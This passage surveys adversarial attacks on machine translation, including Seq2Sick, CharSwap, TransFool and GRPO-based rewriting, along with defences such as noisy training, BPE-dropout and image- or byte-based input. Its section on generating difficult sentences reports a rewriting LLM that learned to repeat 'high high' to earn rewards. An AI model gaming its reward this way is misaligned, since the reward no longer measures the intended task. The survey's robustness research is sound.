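In another early attack, *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) changed whole words instead of letters. They tried to control what a word-based English–German model's translation contained while changing as few words as possible. The new translation must differ from the original at every position in the non-overlapping attack, and must include one or more chosen German words in the keyword attack.

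Let xᵢ be the model's vector for word i and δᵢ the change that the attack makes to it. Seq2Sick looks for the changes that minimise

$$L(X+\delta) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \min_{w \in W} \lVert x_i + \delta_i - w \rVert_2,$$

where W is the set of vectors that belong to real words, and every xᵢ + δᵢ has to be in W.

The term L measures how far the attack is from its goal. The second term is a group lasso. It treats all the numbers in δᵢ as one group and tends to push whole groups to exactly zero, so most words stay as they are. With an ordinary squared penalty, the attack would change nearly every word a little. The third term keeps the altered vectors close to those of real words.

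The search uses projected gradient descent. In each round it moves the vectors in the direction that lowers the total, then replaces each with the nearest vector in W. The replacement has to happen in every round. When Cheng and colleagues converted the vectors to words only at the end of the search, the keyword attack failed on all 100 texts they tried in a summarisation task.

For the two goals, let z_t^(w) be the model's score for word w at position t of the translation, and let s_t be the word originally there. The loss for the non-overlapping attack is

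$$L = \sum_t \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\Big\}.$$

It falls as other words overtake the original one, and stops falling once they lead by a margin ε. For keywords k₁, k₂ and so on, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i \min_t \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq k_i} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k_i)}\Big\}.$$

The minimum over t lets each keyword appear at whichever position is easiest. The program also blocks positions that already hold a keyword, so that it does not try to place two keywords in the same position.

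Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on 500 image captions averaging 11.5 words each. The last column shows how similar the altered English was to the original, measured by BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Goal | Success | Words changed | Similarity of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 89.4% | 3.5 | 0.349 |
| One keyword | 100% | 1.8 | 0.705 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 | 0.303 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 | 0.205 |

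The attacks often succeed, but they change many words. Forcing three keywords into the translation required changing almost half the words in an average caption. The non-overlapping goal is also easier to meet than its name suggests, because a word may reappear in a different position. In one successful attack, "Wasser" (water) appears in both translations, one place later in the second.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that translation models are harder to attack than image classifiers. An attacker can change an image by amounts too small to see, but people easily notice a changed word.

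### When a different translation is the right one

In one successful attack, Seq2Sick changed the caption "A child is splashing in the water" to "A children is unionists in the water". In another, it had to make the German for "dog sits" appear in the translation, and it changed "Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air". The edited English mentions a dog, so the German translation should too.

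*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) argued that an altered input reveals a fault only if it still means the same as the original. Earlier work on attacks had mostly looked only at the translation, without checking whether the edit changed the meaning of the source. If someone changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", a good translator will produce something different, and comparing the result with the old reference will wrongly count it as a failure.

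Cheng and colleagues used a commercial sentiment classifier to check whether their edits preserved meaning in the summarisation task. The predicted sentiment changed for only 2.2% of the altered texts. This is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved, because two sentences can have the same sentiment and describe completely different events.

The objection applies less to misspellings than to word substitutions, as long as the misspellings are few. In a test of the original HotFlip attack, people sorted altered news texts by topic almost as accurately as clean ones (85.7% against 87.5%). Some attacks on translation made much heavier edits. To change "competition" to "throwaway" in the translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues' program turned the German "Wettbewerb" into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". No reader could recover the original word from that, so the mistranslation is hard to count as a fault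 in the model.

### Measuring both sides of an attack

Michel and colleagues proposed scoring an attack on both the source and the translation. Let x be the source sentence and x̂ its altered version. Let y be the reference translation, y_M the model's translation of x, and ŷ_M its translation of x̂. The first quantity is the source similarity s_src(x, x̂), from 0 to 1. The second is the relative loss in similarity to the reference:

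$$d_{\text{tgt}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y_M) - s_{\text{tgt}}(y, \hat y_M)}{s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y_M)}\right).$$

Using the relative loss makes it possible to compare language pairs that differ in difficulty. The success of the attack is the sum,

$$S = s_{\text{src}} + d_{\text{tgt}}.$$

S is greater than 1 exactly when d_tgt is greater than 1 − s_src, that is, when the translation lost more meaning than the source did.

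One of their examples is the French sentence "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès" (roughly, "They reinvest it directly by starting more lawsuits"). The attack altered three words, giving "Ilss", "dierctement" and "engagaent". With chrF as the measure of similarity, the altered French scored 80.89 out of 100 against the original. The model had first translated the sentence as "They direct it directly by engaging more cases". After the attack, its output was little more than the French fragment "de plus", a relative loss of 84.06%. Therefore

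$$S = 0.8089 + 0.8406 = 1.6495.$$

The source lost 19% of its similarity and the translation 84%, so this is a clear success.

Their example of a failed attack shows a weakness in the measure, because a person would probably call the attack a success. "C'était en Juillet 1969" became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which is still easy to read, yet its source similarity was only 54.46 because two swaps affect a large part of such a short sentence. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", losing the month, but its chrF score against the reference did not fall, so the measured loss was zero and S was 0.54.

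Michel and colleagues chose chrF after comparing it, BLEU and METEOR with human judgment. Raters scored 900 pairs of French source sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5 (same meaning and well-formed). METEOR matches words as BLEU does but also recognises synonyms and different forms of a word. These are the correlations with the human ratings.

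| Sentences compared | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, original and altered source | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English, reference and translation | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF was the best of the three in both languages, though its lead over METEOR in English could be chance. Even so, a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 is modest. For French sentences with swapped letters alone, chrF's correlation with the ratings was only 0.383. The measure is more useful for comparing attacks over many sentences than for deciding whether a particular one succeeded.

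### Swapped letters pass the test most often

Michel and colleagues then compared three attacks that each used gradients to replace three words or subword units per sentence. The unconstrained attack could use any replacement in the vocabulary. The nearest-neighbour attack was limited to the ten units whose vectors were closest to the original's. CharSwap swapped letters inside the word to produce a string that was not in the vocabulary, or repeated the last letter if no swap worked.

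For "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unconstrained attack changed the question's meaning by replacing the first word with "construisant" ("building"), as did the nearest-neighbour attack, which replaced it with "interrogez" ("interrogate"). CharSwap only misspelled the word as "Puorquoi", so the question kept its meaning.

The table gives average results for French-to-English translation. The two models are an LSTM, which is the older recurrent type, and a transformer. The last column is the sum of the two scores divided by 100.

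| Model and attack | Source chrF | Relative loss in translation (%) | Success S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based LSTM, unconstrained | 74.29 | 25.59 | 1.00 |
| Word-based LSTM, nearest neighbour | 77.62 | 15.22 | 0.93 |
| Word-based LSTM, CharSwap | 86.62 | 23.60 | 1.10 |
| Subword transformer, unconstrained | 72.65 | 25.28 | 0.98 |
| Subword transformer, nearest neighbour | 76.54 | 18.63 | 0.95 |
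| Subword transformer, CharSwap | 87.99 | 17.85 | 1.06 |

CharSwap was the only attack to average above 1 for every model and language, with scores from 1.03 to 1.10. The unconstrained attack would have ranked first if only damage to the translations counted, but it damaged the source sentences about as much.

These results depend partly on chrF, which counts a swapped letter as a small change and a synonym as a large one. When Michel and colleagues measured source similarity with METEOR instead, the nearest-neighbour attack preserved Czech and German sentences better than CharSwap. Still, swapping letters fits the definition of a meaning-preserving attack well, and translation models of 2019 were clearly vulnerable to it.

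The choice of attack also affects which model seems more robust. Among the word-based models, the transformer lost less than the LSTM under CharSwap but more under nearest-neighbour substitutions.

Michel and colleagues also used the attacks to train the word-based LSTM, pairing each altered sentence with the original translation. When they trained only on CharSwap sentences, later CharSwap attacks lowered the French–English model's translation score by 15.7%, compared with 23.6% before this training. Its score on clean text stayed about the same (55.60 chrF, compared with 55.67). Training only on unconstrained attacks lowered the clean score to 53.39 and gave no protection against CharSwap, probably because many of those altered sentences no longer matched their translations and so the model learned from wrong examples.

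### False successes in targeted attacks

The objection also applies to attacks on particular words. In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated several of these attacks on 1,418 English news sentences and checked the results with an English–Chinese dictionary. They counted a result as invalid if the attack had made a Chinese word appear in the translation by inserting its English equivalent, or had removed a Chinese word by deleting the English one.

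Seq2Sick succeeded on 59.2% of the sentences, but 44.2% of those successes were invalid, so its true success rate was about 33%. For three attacks that aimed to remove a word, between 61% and 68% of the successes were invalid. One of the three replaced 30% of the source at random and was counted as successful more than half the time.

Wu and colleagues then set stricter rules. The attack may not change the English word whose translation it targets, the altered sentence must be fluent, and the output must contain none of that word's dictionary translations. Under these rules, random replacement succeeded against a transformer 10.6% of the time, Seq2Sick 47.2% and a new gradient-based method 72.9%. The model is therefore vulnerable to these attacks, but less so than the original success rates had suggested.

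The dictionary test suits attacks that replace words, but it would be too strict for misspellings because it counts a misspelled word as missing even when people can read it. The stricter rules would also forbid the simplest attack, a typo in the word itself.

### How vulnerable were the transformers of 2023?

Two papers from 2023 attacked the same two families of translation model, Marian and the multilingual mBART50, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

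Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, report severe vulnerability. Their attack replaces words or subword units and minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sim}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}.$$

TransFool minimizes a loss with three terms. The first falls as the correct translation becomes less probable, the second measures how far each token has moved from the original, and the third measures how improbable the sentence is according to a language model. Like Seq2Sick, TransFool adjusts all the token vectors at once and then replaces each with the vector of the nearest real token. But it measures distance with a language model's vectors instead of the translator's, because they reflect similarity of meaning better.

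Sadrizadeh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it cut a sentence's BLEU score by more than half. In translation from English into French, German and Chinese, TransFool succeeded on 69% to 74% of sentences with Marian and 58% to 63% with mBART50. The nearest-neighbour attack of Michel and colleagues succeeded on 27% to 39%, and an adapted version of Seq2Sick on 24% to 36%. Sentences altered to attack Marian also worked against mBART50, even when the two models were translating into different languages. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) had already shown that attacks can carry over to deployed commercial services.

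In one example, the attack replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec" in a sentence about an experiment's most eager participant, which was enlisting 5,000 drivers. The French translation then left out both the eagerness and the enlisting. The edit changes the sentence's meaning, so it fails the strict test of Michel and colleagues. The omissions are still errors, because changing a place name should not affect the rest of the translation.

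By contrast, Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) found in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* that the models were "only slightly vulnerable". They compared how much each attack changed the English source with how much it changed the Russian translation. They argue that a model is behaving properly if both change equally. For most attacks, the two changes were roughly proportional.

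Attacks that swapped characters were the strongest in their comparison. At its best setting, random character noise reduced the chrF similarity of the translations by 0.25 more than that of the source sentences (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.13 for their gradient-based attack on subword units. They suggest that misspelled text is unlike what the models saw in training. But some of the noise was extreme. "Cars get many more miles to the gallon" became "arCs egt myna emro ielsm to het gllnoa", which the model mostly copied.

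Much of the disagreement comes from how the papers measure harm. BLEU for a single sentence can fall by half when only a few words change. TransFool lowered BLEU by 53% to 74% on average, but lowered chrF, a more forgiving measure, by only 22% to 31%. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also left CharSwap out of their comparison because they considered swapped letters too easy to detect. Their results therefore don't show that fluent word substitutions do more damage than typos, and the evidence from Burnyshev and colleagues suggests the opposite.

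### Searching for difficult sentences

Two attacks from 2026 are instead meant to make test sentences harder, because current systems score so well on standard tests that researchers need harder sentences to tell them apart. The new sentences don't have to mean the same as the originals.

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) uses HotFlip's gradients with a beam of 50 candidates. The method attacks a model that predicts, from the source sentence alone, how well systems will translate it, rather than attacking a translator. A second signal rewards grammatical English. One version of the method turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today".

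This would be worthless as an attack in the older sense. Kalikman and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each translation against the new sentence, using a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. Across three systems and five target languages, the average score fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Paraphrasing the sentences lowered it only to 0.88.

Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained an LLM, Llama-3.1-8B, to rewrite texts so that they are harder to translate. The model produced several versions of each text and received a higher reward for those that two translation systems translated badly. It was also rewarded for correct grammar, similar length and roughly similar meaning. On a set of recent test texts, the rewriting lowered the average COMET score from 0.63 to 0.48. Without this training, simply asking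 the same LLM for harder versions had no effect.

Neither method relies on misspelling. An automatic checker found an average of 3.45 language errors in each of Zogaj and colleagues' original texts and 1.36 in each rewritten one. Clean, grammatical English can therefore cause trouble for translation systems, including NLLB, which handled typos fairly well in the tests by Peters and Martins.

Training had to stop at the right moment. After 2,000 steps, the rewritten texts were about as varied as the originals. By step 3,500, the model had learned a pattern that reliably earned rewards, and "high high" appeared 1,965 times in its output.

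## Training on noisy text and changing how words are represented

The most direct defence against misspellings is to include them in the training data. Belinkov and Bisk tried this in 2017 with discouraging results, but a similar experiment two years later went much better. Other researchers have left the training text clean and changed how words are represented, so that a typo alters the model's input less.

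### Training on one kind of error

Belinkov and Bisk retrained their charCNN on misspelled versions of the TED talks, paired with the original English translations. Each version contained one kind of error, at the same density as in their tests, and replaced the clean text entirely. They call this black-box adversarial training because they generated the errors without using the model's gradients. Ebrahimi and colleagues later trained on errors chosen using gradients. The table gives BLEU scores for French to English, with the errors in the test sentences across the top.

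| Training text | Clean | Inner swap | Full scramble | Neighbouring key | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Inner swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Full scramble | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Neighbouring key | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Scramble, key and natural mixed | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

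Each model performed well on the kinds of error it had trained on and badly on most others. Training on full scrambles also protected against swaps, but training on swaps did not protect against full scrambles. None of the three synthetic kinds of error in the table helped with natural errors.

Training on natural errors raised the score on natural errors to 36.00 but lowered the score on clean text by almost 14 points. The clean score probably fell because the program again replaced every word in its error table, which covered 40% of the French training text, so the model was rarely trained on the correct spellings of those words.

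The score of 36.00 also makes the model look more robust than it is, because the training and test errors came from the same table. That table has fewer than three misspellings per French word on average, so most of the test errors had already appeared in training. Belinkov and Bisk found about as many unseen words in the test sentences as in the clean condition, which confirms that few of the misspellings were new. The result shows that a network can learn a list of misspellings, but doesn't show whether it can handle others.

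In the mixed version, each sentence was given one of three kinds of error at random. The model trained on this version had the best average over all test conditions in French, German and Czech, but on clean text it scored 3.5 to 5.6 points lower than the model trained without errors. The average can be misleading because three of the six conditions involve reordered letters. A French model trained only on scrambles and neighbouring-key errors had nearly the same average (35.51 against 35.70) but scored only 18.71 on natural errors.

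The mixed model also translated the scrambled "Cambridge" text, which all three systems had previously failed to translate. Belinkov and Bisk consider the result reasonably good, although it includes the phrase "it doesn't matter which technology in a word".

### What the filter weights suggest

A charCNN's filters detect sequences, so it is surprising that one model can learn to ignore letter order and still recognise words with a wrong letter. Each filter computes a weighted sum over six neighbouring letters and responds to a particular pattern unless the weights are equal at all six positions, in which case letter order makes no difference. Belinkov and Bisk suspected that different filters in the mixed model had specialised in different kinds of noise.

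To test this, they measured how uneven the weights were. The model represents each letter by 25 numbers and has 1,000 filters. If w_{k,d,j} is the weight that filter k gives to number d of the letter at position j, the average unevenness for d is

$$v_d = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{1000} \operatorname{Var}_{j}\,(w_{k,d,j}).$$

These values were close to zero in the model trained on full scrambles, so its filters did little more than add up letters. They were much larger in the models trained on neighbouring-key or natural errors, and the mixed model fell in between.

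This fits the idea of specialised filters but doesn't establish it, because v_d averages over all the filters. A model with some flat filters and some very uneven ones could have the same average as a model in which every filter is moderately uneven. Comparing individual filters would distinguish these cases.

### Averaging the letters

A model can also ignore letter order by design. Belinkov and Bisk's meanChar represents a word by the average of its letters' vectors, so scrambling the letters doesn't change the representation. The drawback is that anagrams such as "form" and "from" have the same representation.

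Trained on clean text, meanChar scored 34.26 on French and 27.53 on German, whether or not the test words were scrambled. These scores are far better than the charCNN's on scrambled text, but seven to eight points below the charCNN's on clean text. meanChar handled other errors poorly, scoring 4.27 on French and 3.34 on German with neighbouring-key typos, and 12.58 and 9.41 with natural errors. All four scores were lower than the charCNN's.

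Noisy training had erratic effects on meanChar. Training on neighbouring-key errors raised its French score on such errors to 29.75, but in German it lowered the score on clean text to 10.04. In Czech, meanChar scored only 3.73 when trained and tested on clean text, which Belinkov and Bisk attribute to the language's complex word forms. But its score on clean Czech rose to 9.97 after training on a mixture of scrambled text and text with neighbouring-key typos. Since meanChar can't distinguish scrambled words from clean ones, this amounts to adding typos to half the clean sentences, which shouldn't make clean Czech easier to translate. Some of the low scores may therefore come from unstable training rather than the representation.

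### A lighter mixture of errors

Karpukhin and colleagues improved translation of natural errors without using any in training. For each word of the training text, their program made one of five choices at random:

- It left the word unchanged (60% of the time).
- It deleted a letter (10%).
- It inserted a random letter (10%).
- It replaced a letter with a random one (10%).
- It swapped two adjacent letters, leaving the first and last in place (10%).

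The program made these choices again in every pass through the data, so the model trained on different misspellings of the same sentence. The table shows how BLEU scores changed from training on clean text to training on noisy text. The test text contains natural errors in the same amounts as before.

| Source language | No errors | Low dose | Medium dose | Full dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.20 → 33.53 | 32.73 → 32.95 | 27.93 → 31.32 | 12.49 → 23.34 |
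| French | 39.61 → 39.94 | 37.34 → 38.49 | 30.48 → 34.07 | 11.48 → 19.43 |
| Czech | 27.48 → 27.09 | 26.63 → 26.51 | 24.31 → 24.91 | 16.64 → 18.91 |

With the full amount of noise, training on noisy text recovered half of the drop in score in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech, and barely affected scores on clean text. The gains were much smaller with the low amount, where 1.6% to 3.3% of the tokens were misspelled. French improved by about one point, while German and Czech hardly changed. This kind of training therefore makes little difference either way for text by reasonably careful writers.

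Belinkov and Bisk's models did better on text with errors inserted at the maximum rate after training on errors from the same table. Karpukhin and colleagues argue that such training is often impractical because collecting real errors takes a lot of work for each language, and mistakes vary between groups of people and over time.

### Why deletions helped most

Karpukhin and colleagues then trained models on one type of error at a time, and on all types but one. The table gives the German scores at full dose. For comparison, the model scored 12.49 when trained without noise and 23.34 when trained with all four types.

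| Type of error | Trained on this type only | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |
| Replacement | 11.99 | 20.23 |

Deletions mattered most. Without them, training on the other three types together did no better than training on insertions alone. Replacements did not help by themselves, but leaving them out of the mixture lowered the score by three points. Swaps added almost nothing once the model had trained on the other types. In French and Czech, too, deletions mattered most, followed by insertions.

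Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions change the distances between the remaining letters, so the character network has to learn to handle shifted patterns. A simpler explanation is that the training may also have worked partly because it resembled the test. Random deletion produces omitted letters, which made up about a third of the German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined. Some of the pronunciation errors drop a letter too, such as "gekrigt" for "gekriegt".

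### Why the two studies disagree

Belinkov and Bisk found that training on synthetic noise did not help with natural errors, but Karpukhin and colleagues found that it did. The studies differ in at least three relevant ways. Belinkov and Bisk used no deletions or insertions, altered all or nearly all the words, and made one fixed set of errors for each kind of noise.

The type of error seems to matter most. In German, training on scrambles and neighbouring-key errors raised the charCNN's score on natural errors by 1.6 points, from 14.02 to 15.59. Karpukhin and colleagues' mixture without deletions raised their model's score by 2.5 points, even though the noise was lighter and varied from pass to pass. Adding deletions increased the gain to 10.9 points. The comparison is only approximate because the models also differed.

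The amount of noise in the training data probably explains the results on clean text. Training on neighbouring-key errors in every word lowered Belinkov and Bisk's scores on clean text by two to four points, whereas the lighter mixture, which left 60% of the words intact, lowered scores by less than one point.

Neither study tested the effect of generating new errors for each pass. This could well help, because a model that sees the same misspellings repeatedly can memorise them, as the model trained on natural errors probably did.

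Later work also suggests that the training noise should match the noise expected in use. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) imitated damaged manuscripts by deleting, swapping and replacing letters in up to 100% of the verses. Models trained with little noise did better on lightly damaged verses, and those trained with more noise did better on heavily damaged ones. Tao and colleagues report that training on noise can make a model robust to noise at a chosen scale, such as changed letters or dropped words.

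### No gain on Reddit comments

Karpukhin and colleagues' noisy training made no clear difference on the Reddit comments of MTNT. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. They call this finding preliminary because they did not try many mixtures of noise.

This is nevertheless what one would expect, because only about 2% of the English words in MTNT are misspelled, and noisy training had little effect on TED talks with so few errors. Many of the unusual spellings, such as "catho" for "catholique", are also far from the standard form, so training on one-letter errors is unlikely to prepare a model for them.

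### Splitting words at random

Byte pair encoding always splits a word the same way, so a subword model rarely trains on the pieces of a common word separately. A typo breaks the word into pieces that the model has had little chance to learn. Training can address this weakness without using any misspellings.

In 2018 Taku Kudo proposed training on several different splits of each word, a method known as subword regularization. The aim is to make the correct translation probable on average over the possible splits:

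$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(X,Y)} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x|X),\; y \sim P(y|Y)} \log P(y \mid x, \theta).$$

Here x and y are random splits of the source sentence X and its translation Y, and θ stands for the model's parameters. In practice, the program draws one split per sentence at each training step. Kudo's method needs a separate model to assign probabilities to the splits.

Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019) proposed a simpler method in *BPE-Dropout*. It uses the same learned merges as ordinary byte pair encoding but skips each possible merge with probability p, usually 10%, choosing again at every step. Ordinary merging rebuilds "unrelated" as a single unit, but with dropout the result may be "un" + "relat" + "ed" one time and "un" + "rel" + "ated" the next. Setting p to 0 gives ordinary byte pair encoding, and setting it to 1 leaves only single letters. The random splitting applies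 only during training, so it hardly affects translation speed.

Provilkov and colleagues tested translation models on sentences in which each word had a 10% chance of a one-letter deletion, insertion or replacement.

| Direction and training pairs | Standard, clean | Standard, misspelled | BPE-dropout, clean | BPE-dropout, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 4.5 million | 27.41 | 24.45 | 28.01 | 26.03 |
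| German–English, 4.5 million | 32.69 | 29.71 | 34.19 | 32.03 |
| English–French, 4 million | 33.38 | 30.30 | 33.85 | 32.13 |
| English–French, 16 million | 34.37 | 31.23 | 34.82 | 32.94 |

BPE-dropout raised scores on misspelled text by 1.6 to 2.3 points. Some of this gain comes from better translation overall, since scores on clean text rose too, but the loss due to misspellings also shrank by 28% to 44%.

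The model's vectors for the pieces offer a possible explanation. With BPE-dropout, pieces that share letters tended to have similar vectors. Of the four-letter sequences in a piece's nearest neighbours, 29% matched those in the piece itself, compared with 18% in the standard model. If a typo produces an unfamiliar piece, that piece's vector is more likely to resemble the vector of the intended one.

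In *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020) tested both methods in eight translation directions. They measured robustness by dividing a model's BLEU score on misspelled text by its score on clean text, which separates its sensitivity to errors from its general quality. With 10% of words misspelled, the standard English–German model kept 74% of its score, compared with 80% for Kudo's method and 84% for BPE-dropout. The ranking was the same in every direction, but neither method consistently improved translation of clean text.

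The advantage disappeared on real noisy text. On MTNT comments, BPE-dropout scored 33.39 for English to French and the standard model 34.15. For French to English, both scored 45.84. On a set of French restaurant reviews, BPE-dropout led by only 0.3 points. Niu and colleagues suggest that their training data, which came partly from the web, already included common misspellings. But the test may have been too insensitive to detect the advantage. BPE-dropout reduced the English–French loss by 2.7 points when 10% of the words were misspelled. At MTNT's rate of about 2%, the same effect would be roughly half a point, which is smaller than the statistical uncertainty of the scores.

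### Reading text as an image

A misspelled word usually looks much like the correct one, which gave Salesky, Etter and Post (2021), in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, the idea of letting a translation model read pictures of text. Their method has four steps:

1. A program draws the source sentence as a greyscale image.
2. It cuts the image into overlapping vertical slices, each of which usually shows a few letters.
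3. A small convolutional network turns each slice into a vector.
4. A standard transformer receives these vectors in place of subword vectors and writes the translation in subword units.

The source side has no vocabulary, so it has no unknown characters. Swapping two letters changes the affected slices but leaves most of the image unchanged.

Salesky and colleagues trained models on about 200,000 sentences from TED talks in each of seven languages. On clean text, the visual models scored 0.4 to 1.3 BLEU points lower than subword models in six languages and 1.5 points higher in German. With much more training data, the visual model scored a point lower than the subword model in German and a point higher in Chinese.

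The visual models handled heavily jumbled letters far better than the subword models did. In the most extreme German test, the visual model scored 25.9 and the subword model 1.9. But when only 10% of the words were jumbled, the two performed about equally, because the subword models could still rely on the surrounding words.

This method handles look-alike characters especially well. When Salesky and colleagues replaced Russian letters with identical-looking Latin ones, the visual model's score barely fell, even with every possible letter replaced. A model that read characters scored 0.2 when half of the words were affected. The visual model also did better on text with digits in place of letters. In one French sentence, "ans" (years) became "an5" and "une" (a) became "un3". The subword model translated a man of 70 who wanted a new hip as "a 75-year-old man" who wanted "a third new hip",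 while the visual model got both details right.

Results on real noisy text were mixed. None of the models had trained on this kind of text.

| Model | Reddit, French | Reddit, Japanese | Reddit, German | Patents, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads subwords | 26.4 | 4.3 | 18.2 | 9.9 |
| Reads characters | 26.7 | 3.7 | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Reads images | 26.3 | 5.2 | 20.4 | 10.5 |

The visual model clearly beat the subword model only in German and Japanese. A character model did slightly better still in German, and all the scores in Japanese were very low. The gain was small even on the Russian patents, which contain Latin letters that a scanning program had confused with Cyrillic ones. With the settings that usually worked best, the visual model took about twice as long to train as a subword model.

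### Image-based language models in 2025 and 2026

In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared BERT with PIXEL, a model that learned English by filling in missing parts of images of text. They trained both on 24,000 clean examples per task and added typos to the test text with MulTypo, which imitates typing errors. The table gives accuracy in percent for both models and for RoBERTa.

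| Task and model | No typos | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | 92.3 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 93.9 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
| Film reviews, PIXEL | 85.5 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| Language inference, BERT | 76.2 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| Language inference, RoBERTa | 83.2 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 67.2 |
| Language inference, PIXEL | 62.2 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 57.8 |

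PIXEL lost much less accuracy than BERT. At the highest rate, typos lengthened BERT's input by almost 30% because misspelled words break into more pieces, while PIXEL's input stayed about the same length. But PIXEL started from such low accuracy that it overtook BERT only on film reviews with 40% typos. It never overtook RoBERTa, so a better text model was more useful than PIXEL at every noise level tested.

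A model can also lose little accuracy because it had little to start with. Tang and colleagues point out that a tiny version of PIXEL lost only half a point in language inference, but was already barely better than guessing.

PIXEL was also difficult to train for a task. Tang and colleagues trained both PIXEL and BERT ten times at each of six learning rates (which control the size of each training step). All 60 BERT runs succeeded. Every PIXEL run failed at the lowest and highest rates, and at least one of the ten failed at each rate in between.

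Models that generate text can also read their input as images. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) found that such a model lost half as much accuracy as a text model did on film reviews with altered characters.

### Reading characters and bytes

Character input makes translation more robust to typos even with large amounts of training data. *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?* (2021) compared systems trained on over 110 million sentence pairs, about half of them back-translated. From English to Czech, the subword system scored 58.5 chrF on news and 43.6 on a noisy test set. The best character system scored lower on news (56.8) but higher on the noisy set (49.7). Results for German were similar, and these findings agree with those of Heigold and colleagues, who used much smaller systems.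 Character systems run about five times slower, which makes experiments on this scale difficult.

Computers store text as numbers called bytes. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, and other characters take several. *ByT5* (2021) compared a model that reads bytes, also called ByT5, with mT5, a subword model of the same size (1.23 billion parameters). Both were trained on clean English examples of language inference and tested in many languages. When each character in the test text had a 10% chance of being deleted, mT5 lost 18.3 points of accuracy and ByT5 lost 11.4. With random capital letters, mT5 lost 19.2 points and ByT5 lost 5.9.

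Training on text with the same deletions narrowed the gap between the models, with mT5 losing 10.2 points and ByT5 losing 8.2. *MANTa* (2022), by contrast, found that byte and subword models performed similarly on noise they had not trained on. When trained on noisy text, the byte models adapted well, but the subword model T5 got rapidly worse as the noise increased. The two results are hard to reconcile because the tests used different tasks and mixtures of errors.

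Byte models are slow because their input is long. ByT5 took about a third longer to pretrain than mT5 and processed language inference examples 6 to 10 times more slowly. Peters and Martins say the evidence is mixed on whether character and byte models are more robust, and they also mention slowness as a drawback.

### Grouping bytes to save time

Newer designs reduce computation by grouping bytes into longer units inside the model. The *Byte Latent Transformer* (BLT, 2024) uses a small language model to predict each byte and starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict. Its groups average about 4.5 bytes, similar to ordinary subword units. H-Net, from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to divide the text as part of its main training.

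Both studies tested their models on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage. Each byte model had a subword counterpart trained on the same amount of data. The table gives percent accuracy on altered text.

| Change to the text | Llama 3, subwords | BLT, bytes | Transformer, subwords | H-Net, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some letters deleted | 53.8 | 58.2 | 30.7 | 32.7 |
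| Some letters repeated | 57.0 | 66.6 | 28.5 | 31.2 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 28.0 | 39.2 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 43.0 | 58.4 |

The byte models scored higher in every test, but their lead was at least twice as large with random capitals as with deleted letters. ByT5 had shown the same pattern. Of these tests, deletion is the most like ordinary misspelling, and H-Net's score on it was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The average scores in such studies therefore exaggerate how much byte input helps with typos. The noise is also heavy, since deleting 10% of letters damages about four in ten five-letter words.

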